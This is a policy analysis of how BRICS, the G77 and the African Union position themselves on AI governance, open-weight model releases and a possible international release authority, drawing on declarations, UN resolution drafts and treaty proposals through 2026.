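# BRICS, G77 and African Union positions on AI governance and technology access

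## The three blocs and the question of who controls model releases

Most developing countries take common positions on artificial intelligence (AI) through BRICS, the Group of 77 and the African Union. BRICS is a forum of large emerging economies, named after Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. The Group of 77 (G77) is a negotiating group of more than 130 developing countries at the United Nations, where it speaks as "the Group of 77 and China". The African Union (AU) is the organisation of 55 African states. Members of all three want more say in the rules for AI, and they want the technology itself, meaning models, computing power, skills and money.

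Both wishes bear on the argument over who may publish powerful AI models for anyone to download. Countries that cannot afford to train such models benefit a good deal when others publish them. But some researchers and company executives want governments to be able to block the release of dangerous models, and a few want an international body to have that power. No international body has it, so how the three blocs would treat one that did must be inferred from the texts they have adopted, their members' votes and their conduct in earlier negotiations over technology.

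### Weights, code and server access

A trained AI model is, in practice, a very large file of numbers called weights. Developers write a program that sets the model's structure and feed it large amounts of data, and training adjusts the weights until the output is good. The weights hold what the model has learned, and those of a leading model cost hundreds of millions of dollars to produce. An open-weight model is one whose developer puts this file online. Anyone can then download and modify it (Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*). Some of these models need specialised hardware, while others run on a personal device.

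"Open source" is an older and more demanding idea. In software, it means that anyone may read, change and redistribute the code under a standard licence. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that many AI releases described as open omit the training data or the full code. Someone who has only the weights can run the model and fine-tune it (train it further on new material), but cannot rebuild it from scratch. Diplomatic texts seldom make this distinction. The declaration of the Paris AI summit in February 2025, which had 64 signatories, not including the United States or the United Kingdom, endorsed open-source AI for the public. Özcan and colleagues note that it did not treat the most advanced models separately. A government could therefore sign it without taking a position on whether the weights of a dangerous model should be published online.

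Most of the strongest models come in neither form. Customers pay to send questions to a model on the company's servers and receive only its answers. Because the company keeps the weights, it can also keep records, refuse requests, repair a fault for all users at once, or close an account. Its government can also intervene. In June 2026, a US Commerce Department order restricting foreign access led Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 temporarily. It had restored Fable 5 by early July, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). A ministry in Nairobi or Brasília that builds a public service on such a model depends on decisions made in Washington. If it used downloaded weights instead, nobody abroad could switch the model off, though the ministry would still need chips and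 electricity.

That independence also makes publication irreversible. Hosting sites can delete a file, which puts off casual users, but copies on private disks and other sites survive, and the developer cannot force a correction onto them. The safeguards that make a model refuse harmful requests come from training, so anyone who holds the weights can train them away, often cheaply. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which users accidentally weakened the safeguards while adapting a model to their own needs. Licences do not reliably prevent misuse either. Meta's terms forbade military use of its open-weight models, and the Chinese military allegedly used them anyway.

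*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) argues that precautions taken before release therefore matter more. It reports that in a test OpenAI ran before publishing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, the open model scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on questions about biological risk that call for tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that leading open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months in cyber capabilities, a figure Hedlin cites. If that lag holds, an ability to attack computer systems that first appears in a closed model will be available for download within a year.

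Hedlin adds that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, naming the GLM, Kimi, DeepSeek and Qwen families. A rule about releases would therefore first affect companies from China, a BRICS member, and would affect the other members mainly as users.

### What a release authority would be

In this section, a release authority is a proposed international body that would approve, delay or forbid the publication of highly capable model weights. It would need a threshold for choosing which few of the thousands of models to examine, and a way to test them before release. Laboratories can submit to tests voluntarily, but only their governments could enforce a ban, which makes the authority a diplomatic question.

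In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues found no international consensus on governing open weights and no common industry standard for deciding when to release them, so one company could judge a model too dangerous to publish while another published an equivalent after minimal evaluation. A year later, *Greater BRICS AI Cooperation from a Global South Perspective* (Jiang, 2026), a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, still found no universally applicable international rules on AI of any sort.

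The proposal that sets out an international veto in most detail comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a full treaty text. Its approval power applies to training. The draft measures a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it uses and sets two limits:

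- Above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, training is forbidden.
- Between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>, it requires written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either side may refuse.

The draft estimates that training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations and gpt-oss-120b about 5 × 10<sup>24</sup>. Both are open-weight models, and under these rules nobody could train another on that scale without a special exemption. A separate limit of 10<sup>23</sup> operations on further training of existing models would also apply to the largest projects to adapt downloaded weights.

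Who decides matters as much for the blocs as where the limits lie. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would appoint the head of the treaty's technical body, and each council member could veto that body's decisions. The council could invite other governments to join its debates and could later admit new members. Until it admitted them, India, Brazil, Nigeria and everyone else would be bound by limits they had no vote on. Scher and colleagues defend the arrangement as reflecting where AI is developed, and acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty is missing.

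*International Agreements on AI Safety* (March 2025) proposes spreading the power more widely through a treaty. Development above a threshold of computing power would require audits of the model and of the developer's information security and governance. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. Most developing countries have no such institute, so their influence would depend on whether the network gave them a role.

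In a July 2026 op-ed, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for a US-led international forum that would set standards, analyse risks and make the technology "available to nations and companies that participate and follow the rules", as SiliconANGLE reported. Two months earlier, OpenAI vice-president Chris Lehane had said that the company would support a US-led global body with China as a member, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026). Altman's proposal implies that countries that don't participate or follow the rules would lose access, which would matter much more to a country that relies on American servers than to one that already runs Chinese models on its own machines.

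Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has proposed something closer to a power over releases, though national governments would hold it. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) proposes mandatory third-party testing of models above a threshold of computing power. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Governments could block or reverse a model's release if the risk was unacceptable. A release can be reversed if the model runs on a company's servers, but not once its weights have been published.

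In a statement that Anthropic published the following month, Amodei opposed banning open-weight models as a category. He wrote that models without dangerous capabilities were a public good, and that barring American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about bad actors, who are unlikely to be legitimate businesses. Testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, would work only if it were global and China agreed to it. The statement names no institution to run the tests. A release authority would fill that role, and it would need the consent of at least one BRICS government from the start.

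### Members and decision rules

Sources differ on how many members BRICS has. Patrick and Hogan (2025), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, counted ten after Indonesia joined in January 2025 and listed Saudi Arabia among the invited countries. The official website of Brazil's BRICS presidency lists eleven: the original five, Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Iran, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. India, which took over the presidency in 2026, uses the same list in its government magazine, New India Samachar (2026). Jiang dates full Saudi membership to January 2024. Eleven is therefore the official figure, though it is less certain that the Saudi government considers itself fully committed.

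BRICS leaders created the status of partner country in 2024. The *Rio de Janeiro Declaration* (2025) names ten partners: Belarus, Bolivia, Cuba, Kazakhstan, Malaysia, Nigeria, Thailand, Uganda, Uzbekistan and Vietnam. Partners take part in some meetings, but only the members adopt the declarations.

BRICS members adopt declarations by consensus, so any one of them can block a text. The Pioneer's *BRICS adopts New Delhi Declaration as Modi seeks stronger Global South role* (2026) reported that the New Delhi Declaration of September 2026 went through only after negotiators had bridged differences between Iran and the United Arab Emirates over the conflict in West Asia. Members can also reach consensus by saying less, as in the Rio text, which merely recalls their "national positions" on the war in Ukraine. This makes omissions hard to interpret. If a declaration does not mention open weights,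 the members may have disagreed about them or may never have raised the matter.

The G77 was founded in 1964 and has no power to bind its members. Its chair, which rotates annually and was held by Iraq in 2025 and Uruguay in 2026, presents positions that the members have agreed beforehand. Each member can also make its own statement and votes separately. China associates itself with the group and supports its common statements but does not consider itself an ordinary member, which is why the group is called "the G77 and China". Russia is outside the group, so a G77 position does not commit Russia, even where it has signed similar language in BRICS.

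The AU is the most formal of the three, with a founding treaty and permanent institutions. Its Assembly of heads of state decides by consensus or, if that fails, by a two-thirds majority. Continental strategies, including the one on AI, set common aims, but each government has to pass the laws and find the money itself. AU endorsement of a strategy is therefore weak evidence of what Egypt or Nigeria will do at home.

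The memberships overlap heavily:

| States | BRICS | G77 | AU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt, Ethiopia, South Africa | Member | Member | Member |
| Nigeria, Uganda | Partner | Member | Member |
| Brazil, India, Indonesia, Iran, Saudi Arabia, United Arab Emirates | Member | Member | – |
| China | Member | Associated | – |
| Bolivia, Cuba, Malaysia, Thailand, Vietnam | Partner | Member | – |
| Nearly all other African states | – | Member | Member |

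Adding up the memberships of the three blocs would count many governments twice and a few three times. Egypt, Ethiopia and South Africa belong to all three, so they can carry a phrase from one forum to the next, though they may not use that position to press for open models.

### Blocking and bargaining

The blocs mostly produce declarations, which are statements of political intent that no parliament ratifies and no court enforces. In New Delhi, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, acknowledged this weakness by proposing a mechanism to stop BRICS initiatives from losing momentum each time the presidency changes, and a digital repository to track the outcomes of past decisions, The Pioneer reported. A release authority would need binding rules, most likely in a treaty, and a treaty binds only the states that join it. Praising openness in a declaration therefore commits a government to very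 little, and it does not show that the government would refuse to sign such a treaty.

A blocking coalition is a group that can stop a decision it dislikes. When states vote, it needs numbers, which the G77 has, but if a scheme depends on particular countries, those countries alone can block it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States halted AI development alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A halt by both countries without enforcement elsewhere would last until the next closest developer caught up, likely in a couple of years. The same applies to publishing model weights, because a single release anywhere makes them available everywhere. China alone could defeat a release authority by staying out. The African states could not do that today, even if united, because none of them has a frontier laboratory.

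A bargaining coalition consents in return for something, such as computing power, funds, seats on the governing council or an exemption for smaller models. Existing proposals already assume such a trade. Scher and colleagues would attract reluctant states with security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and keep economic sanctions in reserve. Altman's forum offers the models themselves. Neither offer includes a vote, though Modi asked for something close to one in New Delhi when he said that the Global South should become a "rule shaper" rather than a "rule follower".

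The two kinds of coalition can be hard to tell apart, since a threat to block is also a way to seek better terms. The best way to distinguish them is by whether an objection comes with terms that somebody could meet. The AI paragraph of the Rio declaration supports either reading. It calls for access and help building capacity, which other governments could grant, but it also makes cooperation subject to "sovereign laws", which would give any member a ground for refusing an outside body's decision.

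## BRICS: the 2025 leaders' statement on AI and the 2026 New Delhi Declaration

In July 2025, alongside the Rio de Janeiro declaration, BRICS leaders adopted the *Leaders' Statement on the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Its 21 short clauses cover subjects from copyright to schooling. The leaders called the clauses "a set of guidelines", invited other developing countries to contribute, and said they were open to revisiting them. Every member government had to accept every sentence, which probably explains why so many of the statement's promises are conditional.

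### Civilian uses, the UN and national law

The guidelines "strictly refer to the use of AI in the non-military domain". That limit is easy enough for a government to apply to a targeting system but much harder to apply to a downloadable model, because a hospital and an army download the same file. Meta's licence terms ran into this problem. A release authority would also spend much of its time on cyberattacks and weapons, so part of its work would fall outside the guidelines' scope. China, Russia and India, the members with the largest armed forces, made no concessions on military AI in the guidelines.

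The leaders were firmer about institutions. They wanted the United Nations at the core of AI governance and wrote that fragmentation and duplication "must be avoided at all costs", which is among the strongest wording in the statement. They worried that a growing number of separate initiatives would widen inequalities between countries and erode multilateralism. By this standard, both the two-member council Scher and colleagues propose and Altman's US-led forum would be steps in the wrong direction.

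However, the same clause recognises "the complementary roles of regional and multi-stakeholder frameworks". BRICS is itself outside the UN system, so it could hardly have written otherwise. The phrase leaves room for African Union strategies and for the AI conferences that India and China host. Whether a government calls a body outside the UN complementary or duplicative can depend on whether it likes that body.

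The leaders also did not propose to give the UN much power over their own AI industries. They wrote that global governance of AI "must operate under national regulatory frameworks and the UN Charter". The word "under" is ambiguous. It may mean only that international rules have to fit with domestic law, and a release treaty could meet that condition because states ratify treaties through their own legal procedures. Or it may mean that domestic law ranks higher, in which case no international body could stop a publication that the developer's own government had allowed.

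The clause on digital sovereignty favours the stricter reading, because in it the leaders support every country's right to set its own rules within its jurisdiction. In the next clause they also asked for less "regulatory fragmentation", without explaining how to reconcile the two. But the sovereignty clause can also support an argument for international control. One of its listed aims is the "safety and security of their citizens from AI risks", and a government cannot protect its citizens from a model published abroad unless other governments cooperate.

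The AI paragraph of the Rio declaration covers the same topics as the separate statement in slightly weaker terms. BRICS leaders wrote in the declaration that AI governance should address the needs of all countries, "including" those of the Global South, where the statement uses "especially". They also made access subject to "sovereign laws", a phrase missing from the statement's matching sentence. The differences are small, but the leaders adopted both texts at the same summit, so a government can quote whichever it prefers.

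### Access, components and patents

Maiva D'Auria's report of the adoption, on the website of Brazil's presidency, highlighted the leaders' declaration that all countries, whatever their level of development, have "the right to benefit from, develop, and use AI". Because the right includes developing AI, an arrangement in which a few countries build the models and sell everyone else a service would not satisfy it. A ban on training above a fixed size, as in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, would restrict the right for every country, including the United States.

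The leaders did not say who has a duty to honour this right, and without such a duty it means little. They "underline international cooperation to facilitate access to AI technology and critical components" without defining "critical components". Advanced chips are the obvious candidate, but the leaders mentioned neither chips nor export controls, and members that make components took on no obligation to sell them.

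The leaders were no more specific about funding. They called for cooperation to remove barriers to finance for AI research, and they expected "domestic measures, including multilateral development banks" to reduce the gaps in capacity and infrastructure. BRICS has its own multilateral development bank, the New Development Bank, but the leaders gave it no task or budget. Any arrangement for access to data must respect laws on privacy, intellectual property and national security, which together cover most of the data a developer might want.

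The leaders' statement mentions technology transfer once, in its clause on intellectual property. The clause seeks a balance between proprietary rights, transparency and accountability that would safeguard, among other things, "the international transfer of technology". It does not require owners of patents or models to transfer anything. The statement is firmer on owners' rights, saying that protection of copyright "against unauthorized AI use must be in place", with fair payment.

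BRICS countries mostly import technology, but they probably support this protection because they see themselves as suppliers of data. The leaders say it is meant to prevent "exploitative data extraction", and in a later clause they express concern about the misappropriation of knowledge and heritage. A developer that trained a model on Brazilian newspapers without permission would breach this principle even if it gave the weights away.

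The leaders also wanted transparency about a model's "inputs and outputs". If inputs include training data, many models that companies now call open would not meet this standard.

### Open source "in line with national policies and priorities"

In a clause headed "AI Should be Open and Promote Innovation Ecosystems", the leaders wrote that they "encourage open-source development" and international scientific cooperation, "in line with national policies and priorities".

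The condition greatly changes what governments agreed to. Without it, a member that stopped one of its companies from publishing a model would be acting against the spirit of the statement. With it, such a ban is ordinary national policy, and the encouragement of open source has to fit around it. Beijing could decide next year to withhold the best Chinese models from publication and still comply fully. A government that favours publication could also use the condition to object that an international veto would override its priorities. The clause protects each government's right to choose between open and closed models, so it protects openness only as far as governments choose it. A release authority would conflict with that right even if it always approved publication, because it would take the decision away from governments.

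In the clause's last sentence, which has no such condition, the leaders "encourage the development of resource-efficient, specialized, and open foundational models". Foundational models, more commonly called foundation models, are general models that other developers adapt to particular tasks. This is the closest the leaders came to endorsing open weights, but it is not obvious which models they meant. If all three adjectives describe the same models, the leaders meant small, efficient models for particular purposes. A release authority concerned only with the most capable models would not restrict these, and could endorse the sentence as it stands. If each adjective describes a separate kind of model, the sentence also encourages large open models, a reading that would suit a diplomat defending DeepSeek or Qwen. The first reading is more natural.

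The leaders gave two reasons for encouraging openness. It builds capacity in research and deployment, and it lets outsiders "scrutinize, audit, and contribute to" AI systems, which should make those systems safer. Supporters of open-source software have long made this second argument, and it also applies to AI models, since researchers can examine a model more thoroughly when they have its weights. But the argument is about flaws that developers would want to fix, whereas the case for controlling releases is mainly about people who download a model to do harm. The leaders did not discuss such people here.

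Opponents of a release authority could also use two other passages. The leaders wanted to avoid "barriers to global AI development and supply chains", and they did not want standard-setting to keep smaller companies and developing economies out of the market. An approval process that exempted small models and charged little for testing would be much harder to attack on these grounds than one that only rich companies could afford.

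### Safety and artificial general intelligence

The clause on safety also leaves decisions with national governments. Under it, countries should address "both immediate and long-term risks" in accordance with their own policies and security considerations. The leaders wanted developers to design AI systems to enable "effective detection and prevention of misuse", including fraud, computer attacks and cybercrime.

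A company can do this for a model on its own servers, but hardly for one whose weights it has published. If governments applied the safety clause literally, they would have to hold back open models that are good at attacking computers. But the openness clause encourages open development and has no exception for dangerous capabilities, and the statement doesn't resolve this tension. The leaders did ask for independent audits, which a release authority would also need, but they described audits for discriminatory bias.

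A clause near the end of the statement covers artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the leaders didn't define. The term usually means AI that can match people across most intellectual work. The leaders called for "a prudent approach", with ethical research, responsible deployment, and economic growth in developing countries as an aim. Their one specific warning was that AGI could worsen inequality and create "new forms of technological dependence" if it were "concentrated in the hands of a few actors".

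Scher and colleagues fear that nobody will be able to control a superintelligent system, so they prefer fewer developers. The BRICS leaders' concern in the clause is that somebody else will control it, which makes a small number of developers a problem. An authority that let two governments keep powerful models while forbidding everyone to publish them would create the situation the BRICS leaders warned of. It would have to offer other governments some protection against dependence, perhaps guaranteed access or a share in the decisions. A member that wants controls on AGI could at least quote the word "prudent".

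The leaders did not address the release of AI models. They did not mention model weights, so "open" could refer to code, data, research papers or the model itself. They set no threshold of computing power or capability above which a model would need special treatment, and they proposed no body to license or approve models. They also did not mention biological weapons, a risk developers now test for before releasing a model. BRICS was not unusual in having no position on open weights, since governments elsewhere had not agreed on one either.

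The leaders promised to seek a common position on two UN initiatives that existed or were about to: the Global Dialogue on AI Governance and an independent scientific panel.

### May 2026: agreement on AI, disagreement on Iran

BRICS foreign ministers issued a joint media statement when they met on the margins of the UN General Assembly on 26 September 2025, while India was the incoming chair (BRICS, 2025). Their two-day meeting in New Delhi ended on 15 May 2026 without one. In *BRICS Meeting Ends Without Joint Statement Due To West Asia Differences*, Husain (2026) reported for the Malaysian news agency Bernama that this was because of "sharp differences" over the conflict in West Asia. The war involved Iran, a BRICS member, and had affected several other members.

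India instead published a *Chair's Statement and Outcome Document at BRICS Foreign Ministers' Meeting* (2026). A chair's statement is weaker than a joint statement because the presiding government issues it on its own responsibility. This one, however, shows clear signs of negotiation. According to *The Delhi Meeting* in India's World, it has 63 paragraphs, two of them with a footnote recording a member's reservation. Those two concern the Palestinian territories and shipping in the Red Sea. A third paragraph acknowledges "differing views among some members" on the Middle East.

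Sudhakar Dalela, a senior official in India's foreign ministry, told reporters that members had found common ground on almost all matters, according to Lokmat Times' *"BRICS Ministers found common ground despite differences," says MEA*. As host, India had an interest in reporting agreement, but the footnotes support his account, and the AI paragraph has no footnotes.

A dispute about a war, rather than about AI, prevented the ministers from issuing a joint text on any subject, including AI. The same could happen if BRICS tried to negotiate over a release authority as a bloc. But a failure among ministers does not mean that the leaders will fail too. The foreign ministers' meeting in April 2025 also produced only a BRICS *Chair’s Statement of the Meeting of Ministers of Foreign Affairs/International Relations* (2025), and some ten weeks later the leaders adopted both the Rio declaration and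 the AI statement.

The ministers gave AI one main paragraph in May 2026, plus a short one on jobs. The main paragraph is far thinner than the leaders' statement of the year before:

| Subject | Leaders' AI statement, July 2025 | Foreign ministers' AI paragraph, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What AI offers | "a milestone opportunity to boost development" | "immense opportunity to stimulate economic growth" |
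| Where cooperation takes place | The UN "at its core" | Praise for AI meetings in India and Shanghai |
| Access | A right to benefit from, develop and use AI; "critical components" | "accessibility of AI resources" |
| Open source and open models | Encouraged, with conditions on open source | Absent |
| AGI | "A prudent approach"; a warning against concentration | Absent |
| Risk | Immediate and long-term, under national policies | "mitigating potential risks" |

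The omissions matter less because the ministers also "committed to implement" the 2025 statement, which carries its passages on open source and AGI into India's year as chair without renegotiation. What implementing them would involve is unclear, since the leaders set no targets or dates and most of the clauses describe how things should be.

The ministers congratulated India on the AI Impact Summit of February 2026 and acknowledged China's World AI Conference in Shanghai and its high-level meeting on governance. Neither is a UN forum, so two of the paragraph's five sentences are about the kind of "complementary" forums that the leaders had allowed for in 2025, and none are about the UN.

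The ministers went further on other subjects in the Chair's Statement. On biodiversity, they urged developed countries to provide money and transfer technology to developing ones, but in the AI paragraph they requested nothing specifically from developed countries. A paragraph on trade covers technology transfer in general, which is to happen "on mutually agreed terms based on national priorities". This wording lets the owner refuse, so it would not help a government that wanted a model its developer preferred not to share.

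BRICS governments support some binding international rules on technology. The ministers encouraged all states to consider ratifying the UN Convention against Cybercrime, and they supported negotiations on a legal instrument to keep weapons out of space. They made no comparable proposal for AI, perhaps because they thought it too early or because China and the others would not have agreed on the content. Still, an advocate of a release treaty could point out that these governments already accept global rules for dangerous technologies in principle, provided they negotiate them at the UN.

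The ministers condemned unilateral economic sanctions, which they said deepen the digital divide, and reaffirmed that members neither impose nor support sanctions that lack Security Council authorisation and are contrary to international law. To satisfy that position, the sanctions used to enforce Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would normally need approval from the Security Council, where China and Russia each have a veto.

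### From Pune to New Delhi

Communications ministers met in Pune, India, on 21 August 2026. News On AIR's *Union Minister Jyotiraditya Scindia chairs 12th BRICS Communications Ministers Meeting in Pune* (2026) gives the theme as "Innovate, Cooperate and Transform (ICT) for a Resilient Future". India had organised this strand of work around digital infrastructure, cybersecurity, skills and start-ups. Outlook Business' *Innovation must remain sustainable, people-centric* reported that after the meeting India's communications minister, Jyotiraditya Scindia, described eight priorities for later cooperation, one of which covered both AI and future network technologies. These ministers deal with cables, spectrum and public digital services, and they seem to have treated AI as one more service that countries need to connect to, not as a question of who may publish a model.

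Three weeks later the leaders met in New Delhi for a two-day summit and adopted their declaration on the first day, 12 September. Business Standard's *Brics adopts Delhi Declaration by consensus* (2026) also reported the negotiations over Iran and the United Arab Emirates, in which the leaders resolved, or at least agreed on wording for, a disagreement that their foreign ministers had failed to settle in May. The declaration has 140 articles, according to Sputnik Türkiye's *140 maddelik BRICS sonuç bildirgesinin tam metni* (2026).

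On AI, the leaders recognised "immense opportunities to stimulate economic growth and sustainable development for all", according to *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi* (Zhang, 2026), a republished report from the Chinese news agency Xinhua. The foreign ministers had opened their AI paragraph in May with almost word for word the same sentence, which India published as part of a chair's statement. On this point, at least, every leader has now accepted the language.

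The corresponding sentence of the 2025 statement presents AI as a way "towards a more equitable future". The 2026 sentence puts economic growth first and uses "for all" in place of "equitable". The change of emphasis suits a presidency that had spoken all year about innovation and start-ups. The 2026 sentence creates no new right or duty, and it does not contradict the 2025 wording on access or open source.

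The declaration is more pointed about who holds power in international bodies. In the English text that El Ciudadano published as *BRICS New Delhi Declaration 2026* (2026), the leaders call for developing countries to have a greater part in "global decision-making processes and structures". They had asked for the same in Rio, where they singled out Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean. In New Delhi they added Asia and complained of the "persistent underrepresentation of developing countries" among the staff of international organisations, including at senior levels. The passage is not about AI, but BRICS governments could be expected to make the same complaint about a release authority if its governing council or technical staff came mostly from rich countries.

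At the summit, Modi likewise called for the Global South to become a "rule shaper", with an equal part in writing the rules. A country can want that without having decided whether the rules should be strict or lenient on open models. India, for example, could sit on a release council and vote to hold a model back.

Groups outside the governments' negotiations also repeatedly raised the issue of access. The BRICS Science Academies Forum (2026) wrote in its joint statement that AI capability "remains concentrated in a few countries and firms", and that this deepens the digital divide. Scientists signed the statement, so it binds no ministry. The complaint is close to the leaders' warning about AGI, but the academies applied it to existing AI. In late October, members of the BRICS parliaments meeting in New Delhi supported equitable access to AI for the Global South, according to IANS's *BRICS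 meet backs agenda for sustainable growth, equitable access to AI* (2026). Legislators from such different countries can easily support access because it commits them to nothing until someone specifies who must provide it.

### China's turn in 2027

China takes over the presidency in 2027 and will host the next summit. Zhang reported that the leaders declared their full support for the summit. The foreign ministers had agreed in May that China, as incoming chair, would host their next meeting at the UN General Assembly.

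The chair has some influence over what BRICS discusses. During India's year, ministers repeatedly endorsed "the Chair's priorities", including digital public infrastructure (shared systems for services such as identity and payments), which India has promoted abroad for years. China could use its own year to give open models more attention, and would have a commercial reason to do so because its companies make most of the capable ones. It could also propose that BRICS define "open", which the leaders left undefined in 2025. A definition that included model weights would turn a vague encouragement into support for the way Chinese companies already release their models, and would make it more awkward for any member to accept an outside veto on publication. But China would need the consent of every other member, including India, which has its own models to promote, and the Gulf monarchies, which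 have invested heavily in American technology.

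## The G77 in the UN negotiations on AI, 2025 to 2026

In September 2024, the UN General Assembly decided to create a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in an agreement called the Global Digital Compact. The compact left their membership and powers to later talks, which Costa Rica and Spain led as "co-facilitators". The G77 had been negotiating over both bodies for six months when BRICS leaders promised in July 2025 to seek a common position on them. Neither body can approve or forbid the release of a model, but the talks were about how to set up international institutions for AI, so the G77's requests are a good guide to what it would want from a stronger one.

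### The Havana declaration of 2023

G77 leaders had set out their general position on technology at a summit in Havana in September 2023. Their *Havana Declaration on "Current Development Challenges"* (2023) mentions AI once, at the end of a paragraph about internet connections, where the leaders asked for "ethical, reliable, and more equitable development, access and use of artificial intelligence". Digital Watch, a service that follows digital policy, incorrectly reported in *Havana declaration* that the text did not mention AI.

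The leaders supported "open-science models", meaning public access to research results. Digital Watch reported this as support for "open-source models", which it thought could shape the group's approach to AI. A government can favour free access to scientific papers without having a view on software, let alone on model weights.

The leaders made much stronger demands about access to technology in general. They rejected "technological monopolies", wanted "preferential access" to advanced technologies, and said that "no restrictions should be imposed on developing countries' access" to information technology and equipment. They also urged developed countries to provide technology transfer and new funding. By December 2023 the G77 was applying these demands to AI, telling UN negotiators that any framework for governing it had to come with "transfer of technology on favorable terms".

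### January to March 2025: a panel under governments

The G77 gives its UN statements the same title, so readers can distinguish them only by date. The first on the panel and Dialogue was the G77's *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2025) of 17 January. Speaking for the group, Iraq said in general terms that developing countries lacked infrastructure and skills, and that the Dialogue needed "a strong intergovernmental foundation".

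In a statement on 19 February 2025, the G77 proposed modelling the AI panel on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Government representatives would sit in a plenary, member states would elect a bureau, and independent scientists would staff the working groups. The panel could commission studies where knowledge was lacking, particularly about developing countries. The group suggested five themes under opportunities, two under governance and only one, "Potential risks of emerging systems", under risks.

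The group wanted the Dialogue to have two tracks, one for governments to discuss regulation, voluntary commitments and standards, and one for companies, academics and civil society to discuss technical and ethical questions. It also wanted the results to include policy recommendations and "shared governance frameworks".

The co-facilitators' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), which the United Nations published on 28 February, proposed a panel of independent experts overseen by a selection committee, and a Dialogue with connected tracks and non-binding results. In its reply of 14 March 2025, the G77 "strongly" rejected the selection committee and any plan to combine the Dialogue with existing meetings. It also opposed moving the Dialogue to a different place each year, which it said could make it harder for developing countries to take part. It wanted fellowships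 or training through the panel, full transparency about funding, and no high-level review of either body.

In a release authority on the same plan, scientists would test models and governments would elect the people in charge. Developing countries are a large majority of UN members, so they could decide those elections if they voted together. The United States and China would have little reason to accept that arrangement for decisions about their own companies' products.

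### From the first draft to the resolution

The first draft, dated 19 March, partly met the G77's position. CADE, a civil society project that followed the talks, reports in *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* that the Secretary-General would appoint 20 experts and the General Assembly would elect a 40-member advisory committee. The United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* page lists five readings of this draft in six weeks. The revision of 15 May came closest to what the G77 had asked for. CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* describes a new "Plenary on AI", a General Assembly body that would meet twice a year and elect half of the committee that would choose the panel.

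The plenary stayed in the text for less than three weeks. The co-facilitators removed it in the United Nations' second revised draft (June 2025) and made the Secretary-General responsible for recommending all 40 members. They also reduced the Dialogue's capacity-building topic to "capacity gaps".

Later drafts restored some of what the group wanted. The third revision, of 24 June, expanded the topic of capacity gaps to cover access to AI applications, high-performance computing and skills, and required donors' contributions to the two bodies to be public. The co-facilitators dropped governments' nominations to the panel from the fourth revision, of 17 July, but the final text reinstated them. The fourth revision also provided for governments to negotiate a declaration on AI governance, which the final text replaced with consultations on "common understandings".

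The UN General Assembly adopted the result, resolution 79/325, without a vote on 26 August 2025. The resolution sets out the *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) of the two bodies.

| The G77's requests, February and March 2025 | Resolution 79/325 |
|---|---|
| A plenary of governments within the panel | No plenary; the panel's co-chairs meet the General Assembly up to twice a year |
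| Governments elect the bureau; no selection committee | The Secretary-General recommends 40 experts, with "due consideration" to governments' nominees, and the Assembly appoints them; the panel elects its own co-chairs |
| Power to commission studies | Assessments of existing research |
| Fellowships or training through the panel | None; UN agencies may draw on the panel's work in their own programmes |
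| Policy recommendations and shared frameworks from the Dialogue | A summary by the co-chairs, then consultations on "common understandings" in 2027 |
| A separate track for governments | A governmental segment in a plenary open to others |
| No change of location each year | Geneva and New York in turn |
| No merger with existing meetings | A separate Dialogue of up to two days, held alongside other UN meetings |
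| Support for developing countries to take part | Travel money, if donors volunteer it |
| Transparent funding | Donors' contributions are public |
| No high-level review | The Assembly may decide at a review in 2027 whether to continue the arrangements |

The group won smaller points but not its largest, government control of the panel. It may have given up the plenary in exchange for the fuller wording on capacity building, which appeared in the next draft, but the drafts don't show who asked for each change. The wording came with no new money. UN agencies are to help "within their respective mandates and resources", and the Secretary-General has to support the panel and the Dialogue from existing funds.

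In the G77's statement at the adoption, Iraq said the group was "pleased to join consensus" but warned others not to mistake its flexibility for willingness to compromise on "core priorities". The first of these was capacity building, followed by a role in nominations, a clear outcome for the Dialogue, and continuity. The group did reasonably well on nominations but poorly on the Dialogue's outcome, and continuity now depends on the review it had opposed.

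The resolution also limits both bodies to "the non-military domain", the same limit BRICS leaders put on their own guidelines seven weeks earlier. The G77 had asked for a focus on sustainable development, and the Assembly made development and closing digital divides the stated aims of the Dialogue. It also listed safety and human rights among the topics.

### How open models got onto the agenda

The last of the Dialogue's seven topics is "the development of open-source software, open data and open artificial intelligence models". Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* confirms that this topic was new in the June draft. The G77 had not asked for it in any of its statements on the resolution. The group also sent the co-facilitators more detailed written proposals, so it may have asked for the topic in those, or an individual government may have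 proposed it.

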